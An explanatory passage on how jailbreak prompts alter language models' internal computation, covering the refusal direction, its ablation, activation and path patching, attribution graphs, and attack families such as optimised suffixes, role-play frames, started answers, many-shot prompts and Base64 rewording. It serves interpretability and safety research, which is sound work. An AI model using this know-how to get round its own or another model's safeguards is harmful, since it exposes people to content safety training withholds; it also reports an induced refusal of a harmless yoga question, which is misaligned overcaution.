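# How jailbreak prompts change the internal computation of language models

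## How a chat model comes to refuse, and what a jailbreak prompt is

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then train the network to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. This safety training mostly works when someone states a harmful request plainly, but it works less reliably when they put the same request inside a role-play or add a strange string of characters after it.

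Researchers can study what differs inside the model between those two cases using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations of a trained network. Most of this work uses models that are small and open enough for outsiders to measure. The results make sense only if the reader knows what happens inside a model during an ordinary refusal.

### From the request to the first word of the answer

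When a user asks a chat model how to make a bomb, software puts the question into a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's answer begins. The model receives the result as tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. The tokens that mark the start of the answer are called assistant-start tokens, and they are the last ones the model processes before it generates the answer.

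The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and this running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers use it to pass results to one another. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer does this at token position $i$:

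$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Different layers can therefore write to different directions without interfering with one another, and what a layer writes stays unless a later layer cancels it. So a signal that marks a request as harmful can remain in the stream while other components add a signal for compliance in another direction.

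The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much the head reads from position $j$. The fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ sets what it copies from there and in what form it writes the copy. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable. The weights at any one position sum to one, so extra attention to one stretch of the prompt leaves less for the rest. This matters for jailbreaks because a head that normally copies evidence of harm can copy almost none of it when it reads from somewhere else, even though $W_{OV}$ is unchanged.

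An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position, computing something new from the combination of information the heads have gathered there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the first token of the answer comes from that distribution.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces this process for the bomb question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The paper describes the process in terms of features, units that tend to be active for one recognisable kind of content. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Those combine with features for a dialogue between a human and an assistant to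 activate a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals. This cluster raises the probability of "I", which is very often the first word of Claude's refusals.

A request can be harmful even if no single word in it is. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, though it will advertise either product alone. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining and that later training connects these to general harmful-request features. They support this idea with the finding that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. These traces are selected successes, because the method gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

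### The refusal direction

A much simpler description of refusal came first, and most later work on jailbreaks builds on it or argues with it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one direction in the residual stream that controls whether a chat model refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. These positions come after the whole request, so the state there can reflect all of it. For a given layer and position, the candidate direction is the difference between the two average states:

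$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate per layer and position. The team kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

A difference in averages shows only that the two groups of prompts look different inside the model, and plenty of differences have no effect on the answer. The causal evidence comes from two interventions. In directional ablation, the researchers subtract from every state its component along $r$, at all layers and positions:

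$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In activation addition, they add $r$ to the states at the layer it came from.

Arditi and colleagues tried both interventions on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench collection. Ablating $r$ lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding $r$ raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga with $r$ added, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

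When the team permanently removed the direction, scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, which suggests a fairly narrow effect. But scores were consistently lower on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

Despite the word "single" in the paper's title, some models still refuse many harmful requests after the direction $r$ is removed, at least when the prompt contains other reasons to refuse. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer according to a stated judge, here the classifier that comes with the HarmBench test set. For Llama-2 7B without the direction, the rate was 79.9% when they left out the model's default system prompt (standing instructions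 that precede the conversation) and 22.6% when they kept it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Alibaba's Qwen models showed no such gap.

It is also unclear what $r$ represents. The harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones both in being harmful and in being refused, and averaging cannot separate these two differences. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might equally represent harm or danger. Later studies, reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), separate a signal for harm from a signal for refusal. Papers also differ in which prompts they average. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, so its "refusal direction" is based on the model's behaviour rather than the prompts' content.

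### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea of a single refusal direction by searching for directions in a different way. They adjusted a random vector by gradient descent until it passed both of the earlier tests, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. They then extended the search to cones, where a cone is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions control refusal. As the number of dimensions grows, more of the directions sampled from a cone work poorly, especially in the smaller models.

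A cone's five perpendicular directions could still reflect one mechanism, because later layers mix what earlier ones keep separate. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than ablating the original difference-in-means direction.

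This is fairly good evidence for several mechanisms, but the search for every new direction used the same target refusals and harmful answers, which the team produced by adding or ablating the original direction. The paper lists these shared targets among its limitations.

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can change a model's activation along such a direction. They optimised suffixes partly to reduce the activation along one of the independent directions, and these suffixes overcame the model's refusal 36% of the time. An attack could therefore work partly through a direction that a measurement of $r$ would miss.

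*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks a capability, and found that each had its own direction. But steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper proposes that this is because the categories share a core of refusal features, while other features shape the style of the refusal.

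Researchers still use the single direction because it takes little computation and works reasonably well. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) treats it as a first-order description to which further directions can be added, which seems about right.

### Features, transcoders and circuits

Researchers can use a direction to detect that a model is refusing, but not to identify what triggered the refusal. That requires smaller units of analysis. Individual neurons are poorly suited to this because most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

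A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these mixtures. It represents a state of the model as a sum of a few active units, called features, from a very large set. It is trained to rebuild the state accurately with as few features as possible. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two chat models, with 8 features for every dimension of the stream in one and 32 in the other.

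A transcoder also produces features, but it predicts the output of an MLP from its input, so researchers can put it in the MLP's place and follow how one feature feeds the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The trace of the bomb question relied on one with 30 million features. When the best version replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer test model, the model picked the same next token as the original only about half the time. Even matching outputs would not prove that the transcoder computes them the way the model does. A post on the forum LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, describes a toy model in which the transcoder replaces a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still reproduces the behaviour.

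A circuit is a set of components (heads, MLPs or features) and connections that together account for most of a behaviour. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) count about 1.6 million possible connections in Llama-2 7B, and researchers have to find the small fraction that matters. They do this by patching (copying a state from one run of the model into another) or by drawing attribution graphs, which map which features influence which others on a given prompt.

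### The main kinds of jailbreak

The usual setting for these tools is a pair of runs. In one, the model gets the plain request and refuses. In the other, attack text surrounds or follows the same request and the model complies. Most of the attacks in the literature belong to a handful of families:

- Optimised suffixes. A search program tries out tokens after the request and keeps those that make an agreeing first word more likely. The result is usually unreadable. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the standard program.
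- Role-play and templates. A reusable frame tells the model to answer as a character without restrictions, or sets rules for the answer that rule out an ordinary refusal.
- Continuation of a started answer. The attack text gets the model to open with an agreeable phrase, after which a refusal would be an odd way to go on.
- Many examples. A long prompt shows the model invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, one after another, and then puts the real request.
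- Rewording. The attacker recasts the request itself, for instance by changing the tense so that it asks about the past, by translating it or by encoding it.

When a jailbreak rewords the request, the prompt is hard to divide into request and attack text because the request no longer appears in its original form. This also makes it harder to define a fair comparison with the refused run.

Some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. Arditi and colleagues report that, on HarmBench, suffixes optimised for each request succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama-2 7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded 0.1% of the time on the same Llama model and 28.4% on the Qwen model. Successful jailbreaks can also be scarce. Yin and colleagues began with roughly 10,000 attack prompts and kept only pairs in which the model refused the original request and answered the attacked version.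 This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 7B and 176 for Llama-3 8B. Researchers' knowledge of what happens inside a jailbroken model comes from examples filtered in this way.

### Two explanations from training

The best-known account of why jailbreaks work, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), predates nearly all of this internal evidence. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of the models they tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They reasoned from how developers train such models and checked their reasoning by designing attacks.

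Their first explanation is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for being safe, and an attack can set these goals against one another. A request to begin with a cheerful agreement looks harmless, so a model trained to follow instructions tends to obey it. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation in ordinary text. The wording of the attack matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with "Hello!", the attack stopped working on GPT-4. Another attack, which forbade the usual phrases of refusal, also failed when they inverted its rules.

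The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, because the internet contains it, but safety training probably includes few or no harmful requests in Base64. The model can then follow a harmful request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it.

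Attacks built on these two principles succeeded on over 96% of the prompts in the evaluation and on all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. The models are long out of date, so these success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The principles are still useful, and many attacks draw on both. For instance, an optimised suffix is chosen to make the model begin its reply with an agreeing word, which exploits competing objectives, and the suffix is also unlike anything in safety training, which fits the other principle.

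Neither principle explains what happens during a single pass through the model. With competing objectives, the harm signal could be as strong as ever but outweighed by something else, or the attack text could keep that signal from forming. A Base64 request might get through because no harm feature responds to encoded text, or because harm features respond but fail to trigger refusal. The model's answer would look the same in all these cases. Mehrbod and colleagues criticize earlier work for linking jailbreaks to failures of safety training while leaving the internal processing poorly understood. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair of explanations a prominent hypothesis.

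### What can change inside the model

A jailbroken run can differ from a run on the plain request in three basic ways. A component can be suppressed, meaning it is much less active than on the plain request. A component can be emergent, meaning it is weak or inactive on the plain request but clearly active on the jailbreak. Information can also be rerouted between different positions or components, so a component may stay fully active while its output no longer reaches the parts of the model that would normally use it.

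These changes can occur together, and one can cause another. When Arditi and colleagues appended an optimised suffix to harmful requests in Qwen 1.8B, the heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction contributed far less. These heads had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

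## How a refused run is compared with a jailbroken one

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with and without a jailbreak suffix, and found that the suffix weakened certain attention heads in Qwen 1.8B. Most claims about what happens inside a jailbroken model rest on a comparison like this. How well the comparison supports the claim depends on which prompts the researchers compared, and on whether they changed anything inside the model or only measured it.

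### Choosing the pair of prompts

Comparing two prompts can only reveal components that respond to a difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that deal with the landmark. If the comparison is instead with an Italian translation, it reveals those that deal with language, and the components that recall facts may not show up, since both prompts use them.

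The obvious way to study a jailbreak is to compare the model's run on a plain request with its run on the same request plus attack text. Yin and colleagues built their dataset from such pairs. Because the request stays the same, its topic cannot explain a difference between the runs. But the attack text may add a fictional character, a required format or a string of odd symbols, and each of these also changes the model's internal activations. A feature that responds to fiction will look like an emergent component in a role-play jailbreak even if it has no effect on refusal.

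Researchers can instead keep the attack text fixed and change the request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compares harmful requests with benign ones of the same topic and form. This comparison shows whether the model still separates harmful from harmless requests while under attack. To learn what the attack changed, researchers must also measure the same two requests without the attack text. The comparison also depends on how well the benign versions are written. Chowdhury and colleagues later found two defective ones in one of their sets, including one that was still harmful.

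The loosest comparison pairs an attacked prompt with an unrelated benign one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) gives a request for a cake recipe as an example. The two prompts then differ in topic, harmfulness, length and attack text all at once, so a real difference in the model's computation may have nothing to do with jailbreaking. A feature for explosives, for instance, would count as emergent simply because cake recipes do not mention explosives.

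### Reading a signal along a direction

The simplest measurement is a projection. Researchers take a vector from the model, such as a head's output $o$ at the last position of the prompt, and compute how far it points along a direction of interest:

$$s = \hat{r}^{\top} o$$

If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, a large positive $s$ means that the head is writing towards refusal. The same calculation works for the whole residual stream. Raw projections are hard to compare between heads, though, because some heads write large vectors on every prompt and others write small ones. Yin and colleagues therefore express a head's average score relative to its scores on benign prompts, which have mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$:

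$$z = \frac{\bar{s} - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head's scores on benign prompts have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On plain harmful requests its mean score is 2.2, so $z = (2.2 - 0.2)/0.5 = 4$. Adding attack text to the same requests lowers the mean to 0.7, so $z = (0.7 - 0.2)/0.5 = 1$. The head is now a suppressed component, although it is still somewhat more active than on benign prompts.

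An average can hide a lot. The attacked mean of 0.7 could arise because nearly every prompt scored about 0.7. It could also arise because half the prompts scored around 2.2 and the other half around −0.8, in which case the attack left the head alone on half of them. To tell these cases apart, Yin and colleagues compare whole distributions using the overlap coefficient:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\, dx$$

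where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the densities of the head's scores on two kinds of prompt. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap at all. In the invented example, the plain and attacked scores would overlap by at least 0.5 if half the prompts behaved exactly as before, and by very little if all the attacked scores sat close to 0.7. Yin and colleagues count an overlap below 0.5 as a real separation and sort heads by it. Their sorting stays stable for cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6.

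Both measurements describe what a head writes. Neither shows whether the model's answer depends on it.

### From components to output words

Before the model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. Leaving out normalisation, a token's logit is a linear function of the final residual stream vector, and that vector is a sum of everything the components have written. So researchers can divide a logit into one contribution per component. For jailbreaks, the useful quantity is the difference between the logit of a refusing first word, such as "I", and that of a complying one, such as "Sure":

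$$D = \ell_{\text{refuse}} - \ell_{\text{comply}}, \qquad c_k = (u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{comply}})^{\top} o_k$$

Here $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a token's logit, $o_k$ is the output of component $k$ at the final position, and $c_k$ is that component's direct contribution to $D$.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities, mainly because each component of the model adds to the logits. Raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference also cancels the effects of components that raise both words' logits equally. The logit difference is still only a proxy for refusal, since an answer that begins with "I" can go on to comply.

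Direct contributions leave out the effects a component has through later components. An early head may not promote "I" directly but still supply the information that makes a later MLP promote it. The head's $c_k$ would then be close to zero. This is a serious omission for refusal. In the bomb example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for bombs affected the answer through a chain of several other features.

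### Patching one run into another

Activation patching captures these indirect effects because the rest of the model goes on computing after the edit. In its basic form, researchers:

1. run the model on the plain request and save the output of the component they want to test;
2. run it again with the attack text and replace the component's output with the saved one;
3. let the later layers compute as usual and measure the logit difference;
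4. repeat the procedure for other components.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving on to single heads, neurons or features only where the large pieces matter.

To continue the invented example, suppose $D$ is +3 on the plain request and −2 under attack. After the researchers copy the head's output from the plain run into the attacked run, $D$ is +1. The share of the gap that the patch restores is

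$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}{D_{\text{plain}} - D_{\text{attacked}}} = \frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

This is much stronger evidence than the fall from 4 to 1, because the prompt still contains the attack text and the researchers changed only the head's output.

The percentages restored by different heads, such as this head's 60%, need not add up to 100, because heads can duplicate or depend on one another. The result also depends on how the researchers score it. At +1 the refusing word is ahead, so a yes-or-no measure would attribute the entire effect to this head. A head that restored 30% would raise $D$ only to −0.5 and would count as having no effect, though two such heads together might be enough to put the refusing word ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploration, but think yes-or-no measures can suit the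 final test of a hypothesis.

Logit differences can also mislead when the edited run is a jailbroken one. "Sure" already has a high logit in that run, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower that logit and look like a partial return of refusal. Researchers can catch this by checking the two logits separately, since a patch that really restores refusal should also raise the refusing word's logit.

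### Necessary and sufficient causes

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a head's output from the jailbroken run into the run on the plain request to see whether refusal breaks down. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the repair of a disrupted run denoising. Denoising shows whether the head's normal output is enough to restore refusal, given everything else in the jailbroken run, while noising shows whether that output is necessary for refusal on the plain request.

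Patching in the two directions can give different results. Suppose the model refuses only if heads A and B are both active, and the attack suppresses both. Copying A's normal output into the jailbroken run does not restore refusal, because B is still suppressed, but copying A's suppressed output into the plain run ends the refusal. Now suppose that either head is enough to cause refusal. Restoring A brings refusal back, but suppressing A in the plain run has no effect, because B is still active. A researcher who patched in only one direction would overlook head A in one of these models and consider it decisive in the other.

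Chowdhury and colleagues found such a gap with three attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the heads' outputs in attacked runs with outputs from runs that lacked one part of the attack text, harmful answers fell by 29.5 percentage points. The reverse replacement raised them by only 1.2 points. Most likely, the heads' outputs under attack help keep the model compliant, but only alongside the other changes that the attack text produces.

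A claim that an intervention is sufficient also needs to state what it is sufficient for. Yin and colleagues found that suppressing a few attention heads on plain requests is sufficient to produce compliance. This does not show that restoring those heads is sufficient to produce refusal. They add that real attacks may use other pathways too.

Backup components complicate the comparison in both directions. When researchers disable one head, another sometimes compensates for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation is about 70%, so a head that normally adds 1 to a logit would appear to add only 0.3.

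Late components can look more important than they are. A head's saved output at layer 20 of the refused run reflects the normal computation in the first 19 layers, so copying it into the jailbroken run may restore refusal even if the attack took effect at layer 3. The patch then shows where the missing information is available, which may be far from where the attack took effect.

### Testing a single route

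Path patching confines a change to chosen routes, whereas ordinary patching lets it spread to every later component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method in a study of how GPT-2 small predicts which name comes next in a sentence. To test the connection from a head $h$ to a later component $r$, researchers run the original prompt with $h$'s output taken from another prompt and all other heads held at their original values. They record $r$'s resulting input or output. Then they run the original prompt again, change only $r$ to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference. Any effect must have travelled from $h$ to $r$ without passing through another head. The procedure recomputes the MLPs, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct.

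Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this method can distinguish two arrangements that look identical in ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the answer through head B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Rerouting is a claim about connections, so establishing it requires this kind of test rather than a list of weakened heads.

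Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method from one connection to any set of paths. The researchers name the paths they believe to be important, feed the original prompt along those, and feed a different prompt along all the others. If they have named the right paths, the output should barely change. The score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the unimportant paths altered}}{\text{average change with every path altered}}$$

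A bad hypothesis can score below zero.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase that it has seen earlier in the text, in a model with only two layers. On their adjusted scale, 0% meant doing no better than ignoring the induction heads. The standard account of how these heads work scored 28.2%, and adding further paths raised the score to 48.6%. Since even this simple behaviour in a small model was only partly explained, neat diagrams of refusal in a model with 32 layers deserve some suspicion. They also tie every result to the dataset used, so a circuit that explains one family of jailbreak suffixes may not explain role-play jailbreaks.

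*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) used path patching to score attention heads by how much they change the model's whole output distribution. The score was based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. KL divergence grows whether a head pushes towards refusal or compliance, so a high score shows that the head is influential but not which way it pushes.

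### Estimating every connection at once

To patch every connection in Llama-2 7B one at a time, researchers would need more than a million runs. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections from two forward passes and one backward pass, in which the computer calculates gradients. For a connection that carries activation $e$, the estimate is

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

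where $e'$ is the replacement activation and $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as a loss or a logit difference. The gradient gives the response of $L$ to a very small change in $e$. Multiplying it by the actual difference in activation assumes that the response stays the same all the way.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the patch in the invented example raises the head's score from 0.7 to 2.2, and the gradient of the logit difference is 1.2 per unit of score. The estimated effect is $1.5 \times 1.2 = 1.8$, but the actual patch changed the logit difference by 3. So the method is best for narrowing down a long list of candidates, and researchers can then run the actual patch on those that remain.

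Mehrbod and colleagues applied edge attribution patching to prompts with optimised suffixes. They set $e'$ to zero and measured the loss on an answer beginning with "Sure", so the calculation doesn't use the refused run. This method finds connections that support "Sure" on a jailbreak prompt, but some of them may support it just as much on a harmless request. To find the connections that the attack changed, $e'$ would have to come from a run on the plain request.

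The estimates were also fairly coarse. When Mehrbod and colleagues kept fewer than 10% of the connections, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's output poorly. The researchers got better results at a similar size with subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

An attribution graph traces a single prompt in terms of features instead of heads and MLPs. In the version by Ameisen and colleagues, the nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active transcoder features, the candidate output words and the reconstruction errors. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

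$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it connects to the target. To make these weights exact, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at the values from the real run. Each feature's input, before its activation threshold, is then simply the sum of its incoming edges.

An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Including these nodes makes the graph's activations and logits exactly match the original model's on the prompt being traced. But an error node has no incoming edges and no interpretation, so any trace that reaches one stops there. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source tool for drawing these graphs, warns that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts in error nodes.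 This could be a particular problem for optimised suffixes, because they look little like the text researchers usually train transcoders on.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Because the transcoder may compute things differently from the model, they then change selected features in the original model and check whether other features respond as the graph predicts. The results mostly agree qualitatively with the predictions.

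Comparing a graph of a refused run with one of a jailbroken run raises two further difficulties. First, the attention weights are frozen, so the graph shows what a head carried from one position to another but not why it attended there. If a suffix diverts attention from the request, the refused graph will have edges from the harmful words to refusal features and the jailbroken graph will lack them, but neither graph will show why. Second, the tool by default explains the most likely next words, which would be "I" in the refused run and "Sure" in the jailbroken one. Hanna and colleagues also let users trace the difference between two logits, which gives both graphs the same target.

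The edge formula shows that a strongly active feature can have little influence. With invented numbers again, a feature with activation 10 and connection weight 0.01 contributes 0.1 to its target, while one with activation 1 and weight 0.5 contributes 0.5. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *CRaFT* that features ranked by their traced influence on the answer controlled refusal better than features ranked by activation, which can simply follow a prompt's topic or wording. So a harmfulness signal that remains strong in a jailbroken run may no longer affect what the model does.

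### Common confounds and how researchers control for them

Attack text makes the prompt longer and often moves the assistant-start tokens further from the request. Even harmless extra text can draw attention away from the request. Replacing the attack text with a neutral passage of the same length would show how much of the change is due to length alone.

Patching also requires token positions that correspond between the two runs. Chowdhury and colleagues match the assistant-start tokens one by one, which works because the chat template ends both prompts the same way. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, copies states only along the stretch that two inputs share. This would not help with a suffix attack. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the model's states up to the end of the request are the same with or without the suffix, and copying them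 changes nothing. For the same reason, a suffix cannot change the harmfulness signal on the request's own tokens, so finding that this signal survives an attack is informative only when some of the attack text comes before the request.

Differences in system messages are easier to overlook. In the main behavioural comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues, the plain requests to Llama and Qwen models came with a short system message and the jailbroken ones did not, so the drop in refusals reflects both the jailbreak and the missing message. Gemma showed the same internal pattern, and the message cannot explain it there because Gemma's template does not accept system messages. How much the message mattered in the other models remains unclear. In later experiments, the team kept the system message the same throughout.

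Many studies keep only the attacks that succeed. This ensures that the jailbroken runs really are jailbroken, but it leaves no way to tell what makes an attack work, since a change that appears in every success might be just as common among failures. To check this, studies also need attacked prompts that the model still refuses. It can be hard to collect enough of both. With one of the role-play texts used by Chowdhury and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B stopped refusing 453 requests and still refused only 4. Wagle and colleagues had the opposite problem, with 4 successes in 30 attempts.

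Researchers also need a way to decide which answers count as refusals. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" is quick, but it may count gibberish as compliance, and it can count an answer as a refusal when it apologises and then gives the instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues, who used such a search for part of their data, acknowledge that it does not establish harmful compliance. For their later experiments, they used a language model to label each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or something else. They had no representative human audit of these labels, so they calculated how many would have to be wrong to erase each result. The number was at least 145 of 516 for their largest head effect and three for the 1.2-point reverse transfer.

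Researchers choose directions and heads using one set of requests and test them on another, because testing them on the same requests would be circular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the difference between two averages will usually separate the prompts that produced it, whether or not it captures anything general. Similarly, among several hundred heads, some will look good by luck. Chowdhury and colleagues split their requests into two such sets, but 230 of the 258 requests in the final test had already appeared in earlier analyses. They therefore describe the results as effects that persist on a different set of requests, not as a fully independent test.

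Finally, an edit can push the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Setting a component's output to zero is the crudest such edit. Patching in states from a real run is gentler, but it still mixes two separate runs. When Mehrbod and colleagues removed their circuit for the whole answer, the model wrote nonsense, so they removed it only for the first token. Even then, almost any disturbance might break the jailbreak. To check this, they inserted a random first token, which led to refusals in 28% to 30% of cases. Removing the circuit led to refusals in 36% to 80% of cases, depending on the prompts and the version of the circuit, and the low end of that range is not much higher than the refusal rate with a random token.

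Random controls work the same way for heads. When Yin and colleagues applied their edit to randomly chosen heads, the attack success rate reached only 4.0% on Llama-3 8B and 10.2% on Llama-2 7B, far below the rates for the heads they had selected. Another check is to test the edit on benign prompts. One edit by Chowdhury and colleagues reduced harmful answers under attack, but in Gemma it also raised refusals of benign requests by 87.4 percentage points. Because such an edit strongly affects refusal in general, its success against the attack is weak evidence that it reversed the attack text's effect.

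## What happens to the model's signals for harm and refusal

A jailbreak may succeed because the model forms no internal signal that the request is harmful, or because the signal forms but does not lead to a refusal. In the second case, software that monitors the model's internal state could still catch the request. Early work favoured the first explanation, but later studies found good evidence for the second, at least for some attacks and models.

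### Attacked prompts that resemble harmless ones

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) compared where attacked prompts lie with where ordinary harmful and harmless prompts lie in the model's internal states. They took 100 ordinary harmful and 100 ordinary harmless prompts, similar in format and length, and recorded the model's final state at the last input token. They then reduced each state to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In Llama-2 7B, these two directions captured about half of the variation, and the difference between the harmful and harmless groups accounted for 86% of that half.

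The centres of the harmful and harmless groups were about 90 units apart on this map. Measured along the line between them, the harmful requests were 85.0 units from the harmless centre before the team attacked them. With optimised suffixes added, the failed attacks were 72.6 units away on average and the successful ones 45.5. For all three attack methods in all three Llama models, the original requests were farthest from the harmless centre and the successful attacks were closest. Lin and colleagues concluded that successful attacks move a harmful prompt towards the harmless ones.

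Distance from the harmless centre does not alone explain whether a jailbreak succeeds. One of the three methods was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target model answers. PAIR's failed attempts on Llama-2 7B lay 37.5 units from the harmless centre, closer than the suffix attacks that succeeded. Some of the averages also come from very few prompts, since PAIR succeeded on only 6% of the requests to that model.

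Gemma 7B did not fit the pattern. Its states for harmful and harmless prompts barely separated, and its failed PAIR attempts lay slightly closer to the harmless centre than the successful ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit alignment training. But in their tests, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests made without a jailbreak, so a model can apparently avoid most harmful answers without clearly separating the two groups in these states.

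A more basic objection is that the model's state at the end of the prompt, just before it produces the first word of its answer, may reflect whether it is about to comply. Successful jailbreaks and harmless requests both lead to compliance, so their states might look alike for that reason alone.

### Reading harm and refusal at different positions

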